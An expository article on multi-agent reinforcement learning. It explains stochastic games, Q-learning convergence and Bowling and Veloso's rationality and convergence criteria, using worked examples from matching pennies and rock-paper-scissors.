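# Rationality and Independence as Criteria for Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms

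## Games, policies and learning agents

Multi-agent learning is the study of how an agent, usually a computer program, can improve its behaviour by trial and error while other agents do the same. Researchers in artificial intelligence and game theory have devised many algorithms for this and several criteria for judging them. Rationality, in this field, means that an agent learns a best reply to the others whenever their behaviour stops changing. It is usually paired with convergence, which requires that the agent's own behaviour also stop changing. Independence means that each agent learns from its own experience, without coordinating with the rest. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, proposed rationality and convergence as the two properties a learning agent should have among other learners. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent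 learning is the answer, what is the question?*, credited the pair as the first formal criterion of its kind in AI, but argued that it can be both too weak and too strong.

The game of matching pennies shows why it is hard to learn against an opponent who is also learning. Two players each show heads or tails on a coin. If the coins match, player 1 takes a dollar from player 2; if they differ, player 1 pays player 2 a dollar. Suppose player 2 shows heads seven times in ten. Player 1 keeps a tally, notices the pattern and shows heads every time, gaining an average of 40 cents a round. But player 2 also keeps a tally and, after a run of losses, switches to tails. Player 1's policy, though based on good evidence, now loses a dollar a round. Player 1 then switches to tails, player 2 returns to heads, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. A lone agent in an unchanging environment doesn't have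 this problem, because its best policy stays the same, though it may be hard to find.

### The stochastic game

The standard model for such situations is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has six parts:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a finite set $S$ of states, the situations in which the agents can find themselves;
- for each agent $i$, a finite set $A_i$ of actions (one action from every agent makes up a joint action, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$);
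- a transition function $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that state $s'$ comes next when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$;
- for each agent $i$, a reward function $R_i(s, a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At every step, the agents observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each agent then receives its reward, and the game moves to a new state according to the probabilities in $T$. Agent $i$ tries to maximize the expected value of $r_{i,0} + \gamma r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots$, where $r_{i,t}$ is its reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

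In a stochastic game, both the transitions and the rewards depend on the joint action, so an agent's action can have different results in the same state depending on what the other agents do. For example, two delivery robots might approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. The state records where each robot stands, the actions are to go forward or to wait, and a robot earns a reward when it reaches the far side. A robot that goes forward gets through if the other waits, but if both go, they block each other and the state stays the same.

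Shoham and colleagues point out that two simpler models are special cases. With only one agent, the joint action is just that agent's action, and the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model for single-agent reinforcement learning. With only one state, the agents face the same payoff matrix repeatedly. This is a repeated game, and the matrix is its stage game. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) instead presents the model as a merger of MDPs and matrix games, in which every state is its own matrix game. An action also affects which matrix comes next, so an agent that takes the largest immediate payoff may end up in a state where all the payoffs are poor.

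Games also differ in how the agents' interests relate. A zero-sum game has two agents, and one's gain is the other's loss, as in matching pennies. In a common-payoff or team game, all agents receive the same reward. "General-sum" covers all of these games as well as mixed cases like the doorway, where both robots want to avoid colliding but each would rather go first.

How much the agents know is a separate assumption that varies between studies. They may or may not know the transition and reward functions in advance. After each step, they may see what the others did, or only their own reward. In *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) even consider a setting where a player may not know that an opponent exists.

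### Policies and best responses

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it can depend on everything that has happened so far. An example is "cooperate at first, then copy whatever the other player did last". A stationary policy depends only on the current state. For each state $s$ it has a fixed probability distribution over the agent's actions, $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$. It is pure, or deterministic, if it always picks one particular action in each state, and mixed if it randomises. A repeated game has only one state, so a stationary policy is a single distribution, such as "heads with probability 0.7".

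A learning algorithm is itself a general, history-dependent policy, since it chooses actions based on past observations. It is therefore not stationary while it learns, which makes it a difficult opponent for another learner. A learner's policy converges to a stationary one if the distribution from which it currently draws its actions approaches a fixed limit.

Every MDP of the kind described here has an optimal policy that is stationary, so a single agent gains nothing from a longer memory. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) restate this classical result in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. With several agents, whether a policy is optimal can depend on what the others do. Bowling and Veloso observe that in matching pennies, no policy, pure or mixed, is optimal regardless of what the opponent does.

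Game theory therefore works with a relative notion. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, and $U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for the expected discounted reward of agent $i$. A best response to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that earns the most possible against it:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \{\pi_i : U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \text{ for every policy } \pi_i'\}.$$

In a game with several states, the inequality must hold from every starting state. $BR_i$ is a set because several policies may tie for best. If the other agents' policies are stationary, their random choices become part of the transition probabilities and rewards, so agent $i$ faces an MDP and finding a member of $BR_i$ is an ordinary single-agent problem.

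The payoffs of matching pennies, with player 1's first in each cell, are these:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability $q$. Heads then earns player 1 an average of $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$, and tails earns $1 - 2q$. Player 1's best response is heads if $q$ is above one half and tails if it is below. At one half, both actions earn zero on average, so every policy is a best response. If $q$ drifts from 0.51 to 0.49, a change far too small to notice in a short run of play, the best response switches from heads to tails.

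### Nash equilibrium and self-play

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest ($\pi_i \in BR_i(\pi_{-i})$ for all $i$), so no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Every matrix game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise. The same is true of discounted stochastic games with finitely many agents, states and actions. According to Ozdaglar and colleagues, Shapley proved in 1953 that stationary equilibria exist in the two-player zero-sum case, and Arlington Fink extended the result in 1964 to general-sum games with any finite number of players.

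In matching pennies the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability one half. If either leaned towards one side, the other's best response would be to play a single action all the time, and the first player would then want to change. Rock-paper-scissors has the same character. The table gives player 1's payoffs only; player 2's are the same numbers with the sign reversed:

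| | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Player 1: paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Player 1: scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The only equilibrium here is for both players to choose each action with probability one third. Against an opponent who does this, every action wins, loses and draws equally often, so no action does better on average than another. In both games, each player's average payoff at equilibrium is zero.

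Other games have several equilibria. At the doorway there is one in which the first robot goes while the second waits, and another with the roles reversed. If each robot plays its part in a different equilibrium, they may both go, or both wait. Two-player zero-sum games escape this difficulty. They too can have more than one equilibrium, but each player's expected payoff is the same in all of them. In a matrix game, player 1's equilibrium payoff is

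$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} U_1(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

the most that player 1 can secure against an opponent who replies as damagingly as possible.

Playing an equilibrium policy is different from playing a best response to the actual opponent. Against someone who always throws rock, a player who randomises evenly averages zero, while a player who has learned to throw paper wins every round. Shoham and colleagues illustrate the difference with real rock-paper-scissors championships, which they say are never won by equilibrium players. The man who beat a field of 495 in Toronto in October 2005 credited his success to reading his competitors' minds. Short matches between people, who are bad at playing randomly, are weak evidence about computer programs. Shoham and colleagues also expect two players to tend towards the equilibrium if they play for long enough.

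Much of the theory concerns self-play, in which all the agents use the same learning algorithm. Each copy has its own rewards and estimates, so the copies may behave quite differently. In matching pennies, for example, one copy tries to match and the other to mismatch. Self-play narrows the question to how an algorithm interacts with copies of itself, which is easier to analyse than how it interacts with arbitrary other agents. Shoham and colleagues found that most results in the field covered self-play, usually between two agents, and asked whether there was any reason for this beyond technical convenience.

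### Q-learning

Much of the work in AI on learning in games started from a single-agent algorithm, Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1989. It suits an agent in an MDP that knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. The agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s, a)$, for every state and action. The number is its current estimate of the total discounted reward it would get by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Each time the agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$, it revises one entry of the table:

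$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \right].$$

The term in square brackets is a fresh estimate of the same quantity. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the new state, which the agent estimates as the highest entry for any action $a'$ there. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the fresh one. If the old entry is 5, the reward is 2, the best entry in the new state is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the fresh estimate is $2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 11$ and the entry rises from 5 to 5.6. All other entries stay the same. In a one-state game with $\gamma = 0$, the rule reduces to a running average of each action's rewards.

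Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge with probability 1 to the true optimal values, which the literature writes as $Q^*(s, a)$. Once the agent has those, it can act optimally by taking the action with the highest entry in each state. The proof rests on these conditions:

- The environment is a finite MDP. Its transition probabilities and average rewards are fixed, depending only on the current state and the agent's action, and the rewards are bounded.
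- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes used on successive tries, $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$, satisfy $\sum_k \alpha_k = \infty$ and $\sum_k \alpha_k^2 < \infty$.

The two sums in the last condition require the step sizes to shrink, but not too quickly. The step sizes add up to infinity, so the estimates can move any distance from a bad starting point, while the sum of their squares is finite, so the steps shrink fast enough for the random noise in individual rewards and transitions to average out. Setting $\alpha_k = 1/k$ satisfies both requirements. A constant step size such as 0.1 fails the second, and the estimates then generally keep fluctuating as long as the outcomes are random.

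Beyond this, the agent may choose its actions in any way. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, stress that how the agent explores should not matter so long as it covers all the states and actions well enough. A common method is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability $\varepsilon$. Endless exploration is a strong requirement, as Watkins and Dayan admit, but no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment with less. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, verified a version of the convergence theorem in the proof checker Lean, for an agent that draws its actions from a fixed policy.

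The original proof also shows where the assumption of a fixed environment is needed. Watkins and Dayan imagine the agent recording the state, action, reward, next state and step size of each experience on a card. The cards are stacked with the newest on top and the initial table at the bottom, and the stack serves as a simulated environment. To simulate taking action $a$ in state $s$, a player searches down from the top for the first card that records that action in that state, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and searches further down. If the search reaches the bottom card, the game ends with a reward equal to the initial estimate. The entries in the agent's table are exactly the optimal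 values of this game. As the stack grows, the game's probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach $Q^*$. This last step works because every card is a sample from the same process, which is no longer true once other agents in the environment are learning too.

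## Rationality as best response to a settled opponent

Bowling and Veloso define rationality as a conditional requirement on a learning algorithm. If the policies of the other players converge to stationary ones, the learner's own policy must converge to a best response to them. Write $\pi_i^t$ for the policy from which agent $i$ draws its action at step $t$, and $\pi_{-i}^t$ for the policies of the others. Agent $i$'s algorithm is rational if

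$$\pi_{-i}^t \to \pi_{-i}^* \text{ with } \pi_{-i}^* \text{ stationary} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \pi_i^t \to \pi_i^* \text{ for some } \pi_i^* \in BR_i(\pi_{-i}^*).$$

Take an opponent in rock-paper-scissors who has settled on rock with probability 0.8 and on paper and scissors with probability 0.1 each. The learner's three actions then earn, on average per round,

$$\text{rock: } -0.1 + 0.1 = 0, \qquad \text{paper: } 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7, \qquad \text{scissors: } -0.8 + 0.1 = -0.7.$$

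The only best response is to play paper every time, so a rational learner must end up doing that. The equilibrium policy, which plays each action one third of the time, earns 0 against this opponent, as it does against any other.

In his doctoral thesis, *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, Bowling (2003) adds that a policy's convergence is judged at each step only in the game's current state. If the game stops returning to some state, the learner's policy there can be anything. The definition does not mention chance, but players randomise, so theorems about particular algorithms usually establish the property "with probability 1".

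### What the definition covers

The condition requires only that the other agents' strategies eventually settle, so the others may be fixed programs that never learned or learners whose strategies have converged. Conitzer and Sandholm (2007), in *AWESOME*, ask why an agent would face stationary opponents, given that an opponent who sticks to a poor policy is acting against its own interest. They answer that people often write strategies by hand for complex games, that a defective agent may be unable to change, and that the "opponent" may just be nature. Some agents may also be content with a payoff below the maximum.

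A rational algorithm has to play a best response only in the limit. It may lose for a million rounds first, and the definition sets no bound on the losses or the delay.

The definition requires nothing of a player whose opponents never settle. In the matching-pennies cycle described earlier, neither policy converges, so neither player would violate the definition even if one of them lost a dollar in every round. The condition also doesn't cover opponents that react to history, such as one playing tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), unless their play settles.

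### Why Q-learning is rational

Against policies that are stationary from the start, agent $i$ faces an MDP. Bowling obtains its transition probabilities by averaging over what the others might do:

$$\hat{T}(s, a_i, s') = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s, (a_i, a_{-i}), s').$$

Averaging $R_i$ in the same way gives the expected rewards, $\hat{R}_i(s, a_i)$. At the doorway, for example, the other robot might go forward with probability 0.3. If the learning robot goes forward, it then gets through with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays where it is. Its learning problem is the same as if it were alone and the door stuck with probability 0.3.

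Q-learning uses only the agent's own actions and rewards and the observed states, so it runs in this MDP unchanged. Under Watkins and Dayan's conditions on exploration and step sizes, its table approaches the MDP's optimal values $Q^*$. An optimal policy for the MDP is by construction a best response to the other agents.

The learner's table need not be exactly right for its policy to be optimal. With finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest gap between the value of an optimal action and that of an inferior one in the same state. Once every entry in the table is off by less than half that gap, the highest entry in each state belongs to an optimal action. Against the opponent who favours rock, the gap is 0.7, so the learner prefers paper once all its errors are below 0.35. This argument determines the policy's limit only if each state has a single best action and the learner's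 exploration dies out.

### Opponents who only approach a limit

The definition also covers opponents who are still changing. If they become exactly stationary at some round, the same proof applies, because the table at that round serves as the initial table and Watkins and Dayan's theorem holds for any initial table. Conitzer and Sandholm prove their best-response theorem under this narrower condition, that the others play fixed strategies from some round on. In matching pennies, an opponent who shows heads with probability $0.7 + 0.2/t$ in round $t$ meets Bowling and Veloso's condition but not Conitzer and Sandholm's.

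Against such an opponent, every experience comes from a slightly different MDP. It helps here to view Q-learning as a way of solving an equation from noisy data, which is how *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) presents it. Let $H$ be the operation that turns a table $Q$ into the table

$$(HQ)(s, a) = \hat{R}_i(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s, a, s') \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

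$Q^*$ is the only table that $H$ leaves unchanged, and applying $H$ to any other table multiplies its largest error by at most $\gamma$. A learner that doesn't know the probabilities cannot compute $H$, so Q-learning updates one entry at a time, moving it towards a random sample of the value $H$ would give. $H$ changes when the opponents' policies change, so the learner's target shifts too. At step $t$, the target is $Q_t^*$, the optimal table for the opponents' current policies.

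Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, bound how far the learner can end up from the truth. Their environment may change forever, but in the long run it must stay close to a fixed MDP. The transition probabilities may differ from the fixed ones by at most $\varepsilon$ (adding up the differences over all next states) and the rewards by at most $\delta$. If the largest reward in the fixed MDP has size $R_{\max}$, then with probability 1 the largest error in the Q-learner's table is eventually no more than about

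$$\kappa = \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

In a game, the differences in $\hat{T}$ and $\hat{R}_i$ are at most proportional to the differences in the other players' action probabilities. If the other players' policies converge, both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can therefore be zero. Then $\kappa$ is zero, the table approaches $Q^*$, and the rest of the argument still holds.

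The bound is loose when opponents keep changing, even slightly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards no larger than 1 and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.001$, it allows an error of 4 in a game where no policy can be worth more than 10.

A further difficulty arises when the opponent is also learning. Its policy then depends on what the first learner has done, so the limit of that policy may differ from one run to the next. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the Lean proof) handles this, in a proof about another algorithm, by treating the noise and the drift separately. The noise in each observation has mean zero given the opponent's current policy, which is already in place when the players draw their actions, so it averages out. The drift, which is the difference between the current policy and its eventual limit, shrinks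 to zero over each run whatever the limit is, so it does not need to average out.

### Joint-action learners and minimax-Q

Bowling and Veloso's paper also judged existing algorithms by the new criteria, and Bowling restates the verdicts in his thesis:

| Algorithm | What it observes about the others | What it aims to play | Rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Nothing | The action with the highest estimated value | Yes |
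| Joint-action learner | Their actions | A best response to their estimated policies | Yes |
| Minimax-Q | Their actions and rewards | An equilibrium policy | No |

A joint-action learner keeps a table with an entry for every state and joint action, $Q(s, (a_i, a_{-i}))$. It also counts how often the others have chosen each combination of actions in each state. If the state has come up $n(s)$ times and the others have chosen $a_{-i}$ in $C(s, a_{-i})$ of them, the learner estimates their probability of doing so as $C(s, a_{-i})/n(s)$. It then picks the action that maximises

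$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \frac{C(s, a_{-i})}{n(s)}\, Q(s, (a_i, a_{-i})).$$

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played rock 803 times, paper 98 times and scissors 99 times in 1,000 rounds. A learner that has already learned the payoffs values paper at $0.803 - 0.099 = 0.704$, rock at 0.001 and scissors at $-0.705$, so it plays paper. Over time, the observed frequencies approach the opponent's true probabilities. This holds even if the opponent's policy converges rather than being fixed from the start, because the early rounds make up an ever smaller share of the count. Like Q-learning, the method needs enough exploration for its payoff table to become accurate.

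Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994 for two-player zero-sum games, keeps a similar table but makes no estimate of the opponent's policy. In each state it computes the policy with the best guaranteed payoff,

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi_i} \min_{a_{-i}} \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\, Q(s, (a_i, a_{-i})),$$

and it uses $V(s')$ where Q-learning would use the highest entry in the new state. In rock-paper-scissors it learns to play each action one third of the time. Bowling points out that it does so even against an opponent who almost always throws rock. Against the opponent with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it gives up an average of 0.7 a round forever, or 700 points in every thousand rounds. More data won't help, because the algorithm has already learned the game correctly. In exchange, it is safe if the opponent changes: a player who always throws paper loses every round once the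 opponent switches to scissors.

Bowling makes a general distinction between algorithms that learn best responses, which are rational, and algorithms that learn equilibria regardless of what the other players do, which are not.

### Ties between best responses

When several policies are equally good, a learner can fail the definition even though it always plays a best response. In matching pennies, every policy is a best response to an opponent who has settled on playing heads with probability one half. A Q-learner's values for heads and tails approach the same number, and chance decides which is higher at any moment. The learner may therefore keep switching between always showing heads and always showing tails. Its policy then does not converge, so it fails the definition as written.

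Such ties are common. At a mixed equilibrium, each player's policy makes all the actions the other player uses equally good, so a learner faces a tie whenever its opponent settles on an equilibrium policy of this kind. Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm guards against the problem by changing the learner's action only if another would have done significantly better in the last batch of rounds.

The definition seems even stranger when an opponent approaches a tie without reaching it. Suppose that from round 2 onwards player 2 shows heads with probability $1/2 + 1/t$ in even rounds and $1/2 - 1/t$ in odd ones. If player 1 knew this and always gave the best reply, it would alternate between heads and tails, earning $2/t$ on average in round $t$. Its policy would never converge, so it would not count as rational. A player who showed heads every time would count as rational, although it would earn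 less.

### The payoff-based wording

Zhang states the requirement in terms of payoffs, which removes these oddities. Let $x_t$ be the learner's policy at step $t$, let $y_t$ be the opponent's, and let $V^{x,y}(s)$ be the learner's expected discounted reward from state $s$ if the two play the stationary policies $x$ and $y$ from then on. If $y_t$ converges in every state to a stationary policy $y_\infty$ with probability 1, then rationality requires that

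$$\max_s \left\{ \max_x V^{x, y_\infty}(s) - V^{x_t, y_\infty}(s) \right\} \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The expression in braces is the learner's shortfall, which is how much less its current policy would earn than a best response if both were played against the opponent's limiting policy. The largest shortfall over all starting states must go to zero. The player who alternates between heads and tails now meets the criterion, because both actions earn zero in expectation against an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal probability.

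In a finite game, the shortfall goes to zero exactly when the learner's policy converges to the set of best responses. The policy can keep moving within that set, whereas the 2001 wording requires it to converge to a single best response. The two conditions are equivalent when there is only one best response.

Zhang's version is also stricter because it applies to every state, including those the game no longer visits. An opponent might keep the game out of some state altogether, and the learner then could not learn what to do there. Zhang rules this out by assuming that the expected time to get from any state to any other has a fixed upper bound that holds for all stationary policies the players might use. Under that assumption, he proves that his algorithm is rational in this sense against any opponent whose policy converges.

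A weaker requirement would concern only the average payoff over time. Consider a learner who faces the opponent favouring rock and plays paper in every round except those numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it plays scissors. Each exception lowers its expected payoff by 1.4. After 10,000 rounds, the 100 exceptions amount to an average loss of 0.014 a round, and after a million rounds the average loss has fallen to 0.0014. The average payoff approaches the best possible 0.7, but the learner keeps playing its worst action, at longer and longer intervals, so it fails both the 2001 definition and Zhang's. Conitzer and Sandholm note that a guarantee about averages allows such behaviour, though they think it unlikely in practice. Bowling nonetheless groups algorithms with such guarantees among the best-response learners, since their average payoff against a fixed opponent reaches that of a best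 response.

### Limited learners and endless exploration

Q-learning can be rational even though it ordinarily learns only deterministic policies, because an MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy and so there is always a deterministic best response to stationary opponents. Other limits on the policies an agent can learn may prevent it from being rational. A robot that can't tell two positions in a building apart must use the same action probabilities in both, even if the best response is to turn left in one and right in the other. Large problems often force designers to describe policies with a small number of adjustable parameters, and if those parameters can't express a best response, the agent can't learn one.

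Bowling's thesis deals with limited agents by restricting the set of policies. If agent $i$ can play only the policies in some set $\overline{\Pi}_i$, its restricted best responses are the policies in that set that earn the most against the others from one specified starting state. They don't have to be best from every state, because a limited agent may have no policy that is. In the example of the two positions, turning left more often might help a robot that starts in one of them and harm a robot that starts in the other. Replacing $BR_i$ with the set of restricted best responses in the definition of rationality gives a criterion that a limited learner could meet.

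Exploration causes a similar problem. If a Q-learner keeps acting at random one round in ten, its table converges but its policy never becomes a best response, so it is not rational. Against the opponent favouring rock, it plays paper in the other nine rounds and its random choices average zero, so it earns $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ a round instead of 0.7.

One solution is for the learner to explore less over time. In a repeated game, it could choose a random action with probability $1/t$ in round $t$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so it still tries every action infinitely often, while its policy approaches the one given by its table. Constant exploration by the opponent isn't a problem for the learner, because the random moves are part of the opponent's stationary policy.

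Alternatively, one can treat constant exploration as a limitation, which Bowling models as a restricted set containing only policies that give each action some minimum probability. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the explorer's 0.63 is the most that any policy in the set can earn, so the explorer plays a restricted best response. With several states, a Q-learner may fail to play even a restricted best response, because its update assumes optimal play from the next state onwards, with no random moves. For example, a robot that will always take occasional random steps should keep away from a ledge, but its Q-values for the path along the ledge are calculated as if it would never step off at random.

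### Other meanings of "rational"

Conitzer and Sandholm treat the property as one of two minimal requirements for a learning algorithm, but they avoid calling it rationality because the word already has a different meaning in economics. Economists usually call an agent rational if it chooses what is best given its preferences and beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. That standard applies to decisions, so an agent can meet it from the first round. Bowling and Veloso's standard applies to long-run behaviour and does not refer to beliefs.

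A rock-paper-scissors player may be certain that the opponent chooses each action with probability one third. No evidence can change a belief held with certainty, and under this belief all actions are equally good, so the player can throw rock forever and still be rational in the economist's sense. The player isn't rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense, because against the opponent favouring rock it earns 0 instead of 0.7. A Q-learner that starts with wildly wrong Q-values and plays badly for a very long time can still meet their definition.

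"Rational learning" has another meaning in game theory. In Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 model, each player begins with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using in the repeated game, including strategies that react to history. Each player updates this distribution on new evidence by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to the updated beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play converges to a Nash equilibrium if every set of outcomes that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies also has positive probability under each player's initial beliefs.

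This condition is easy to violate. A player in matching pennies might believe that the opponent shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability, and initially consider all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the opponent always alternates between heads and tails, these beliefs give probability zero to the infinite sequence that is certain to occur. The same beliefs are adequate against a stationary opponent. The player's estimate then approaches the true probability of heads, and unless that is exactly one half, the player settles on the best response, as Bowling and Veloso require.

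In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, the opponents are also updating their beliefs and responding, so each player's initial beliefs must give some weight to the behaviour that results from everyone's learning. According to Conitzer and Sandholm, John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this requirement is unreasonably restrictive. They also cite a 2001 result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that in some games rational learning never comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

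Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's "consistency" is a criterion about average payoffs. In the long run, a universally consistent learner's average payoff is at least as high as the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight. This holds against every opponent, including those who never settle, but doesn't require the learner's policy to converge.

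## Convergence, and the Win or Learn Fast algorithms

Rationality requires nothing of a learner whose opponents keep changing. Bowling and Veloso's second criterion, convergence, requires the learner's own policy to settle. Agent $i$'s algorithm is convergent with respect to a class of opponents if, whenever all the other agents use algorithms from that class,

$$\pi_i^t \to \pi_i^* \quad \text{for some stationary policy } \pi_i^*.$$

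A convergent algorithm need not converge to a good policy. For example, a program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors converges against every opponent. Bowling (2005), in *Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning*, accepts that convergence alone is of little interest and defends it only in combination with some guarantee about reward.

He also lists weaker forms of convergence, in which a player's average reward, the frequencies of its actions, or its expected reward per round converges. If the policies converge, so do all three of these, but average reward can converge while the policies cycle forever. Cycling causes a further problem in games with several states, because the value of a state depends on how everyone will play there. If play in one state cycles, its value does too, and agents in earlier states are trying to estimate a number that keeps changing.

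The criterion has to name a class of opponents because no rational learner can converge against all of them. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies can see player 1's policy. Player 2 shows heads until player 1's probability of heads passes 0.9, then tails until it drops below 0.1, and repeats. If player 2 stayed on one side forever, a rational player 1 would converge to that side, so player 1 eventually crosses each threshold and player 2 switches. Player 1's policy therefore never converges. Minimax-Q would converge even against this opponent, but it isn't rational.

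Bowling wants the class to include most "useful" algorithms. A class containing only stationary opponents would add nothing, since a rational learner converges against them by definition. He and Veloso concentrated on self-play, which he calls a crucial and difficult step towards larger classes. He argues that a designer who ignores self-play naively assumes that the other agents are inferior, because they can't be using the same algorithm.

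### Rational learners that settle are at an equilibrium

If every agent uses a rational algorithm and all the policies converge, the limiting policies form a Nash equilibrium, although neither criterion is defined in terms of one. Let the limits be $\pi_1^*, \dots, \pi_n^*$, and consider any agent $i$. The others' policies converge to the stationary policies $\pi_{-i}^*$, so by rationality agent $i$'s policy converges to a member of $BR_i(\pi_{-i}^*)$. That member must be $\pi_i^*$, because a sequence has only one limit. Each limiting policy is therefore a best response to the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

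If an algorithm is rational and converges in self-play, agents that all use it therefore always reach an equilibrium, although none of them has to compute one or know that it exists. The proof doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach if there are several.

A learner limited to deterministic policies can't approach the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies. If two such learners converged, it would be to one of the four pairs of actions, and in each pair the losing player would do better to switch. Two rational learners of this kind therefore never converge. Q-learning, which ordinarily learns deterministic policies, is thus rational but not convergent in self-play, and Bowling concludes the same about joint-action learners.

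Q-learners do settle in some games, including those that players can solve by repeatedly deleting dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action is better whatever the other players do. Each learner gradually abandons its dominated actions, which may make further actions dominated for the others. They abandon those in turn, until each player has one action left. Bowling left open exactly which games Q-learning settles in.

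### Why gradient ascent circles

Being able to play mixed policies is necessary for convergence in matching pennies, but it isn't sufficient. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, studied players who use gradient ascent. After each round, each player shifts its probabilities a little in the direction that would raise its expected payoff if the other player's policy stayed the same. This is rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense. Against a fixed opponent the direction never changes, so the player keeps shifting until it always plays its best action, or doesn't shift at all if all actions are equally good.

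In matching pennies, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1's expected payoff is $V_1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$ and player 2's is $V_2 = -V_1$, so the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial p} = 2(2q - 1), \qquad \frac{\partial V_2}{\partial q} = -2(2p - 1).$$

Player 1 moves towards the side that player 2 favours, and player 2 moves away from the side that player 1 favours. It is easiest to measure both policies from the equilibrium, with $x = p - \tfrac12$ and $y = q - \tfrac12$. If the steps are infinitesimally small, the policies then follow

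$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 4y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -4x.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium, $x^2 + y^2$, changes at the rate $2x \cdot 4y + 2y \cdot (-4x) = 0$, so the pair of policies circles the equilibrium at a constant distance forever. If that circle would take a probability below 0 or above 1, the pair slides along the boundary until it joins the largest circle that fits, which has radius one half. On that circle, player 1's expected payoff swings between plus and minus 50 cents a round. Over a full turn it averages zero, which is the equilibrium payoff.

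Singh and colleagues proved that something similar holds for every game with two players and two actions each. Either the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or they keep cycling while each player's average payoff converges to its payoff at an equilibrium. The outcome depends on two numbers. Write $r_{jk}$ for player 1's payoff when player 1 takes action $j$ and player 2 takes action $k$, and $c_{jk}$ for player 2's, and let

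$$u = r_{11} - r_{12} - r_{21} + r_{22}, \qquad u' = c_{11} - c_{12} - c_{21} + c_{22}.$$

The number $u$ measures how strongly player 2's policy affects player 1's incentive to choose its first action, and $u'$ does the same with the roles reversed. The policies can cycle only if both players mix at the equilibrium and $u$ and $u'$ have opposite signs, so that one player is chasing and the other escaping. In matching pennies, $u = 4$ and $u' = -4$.

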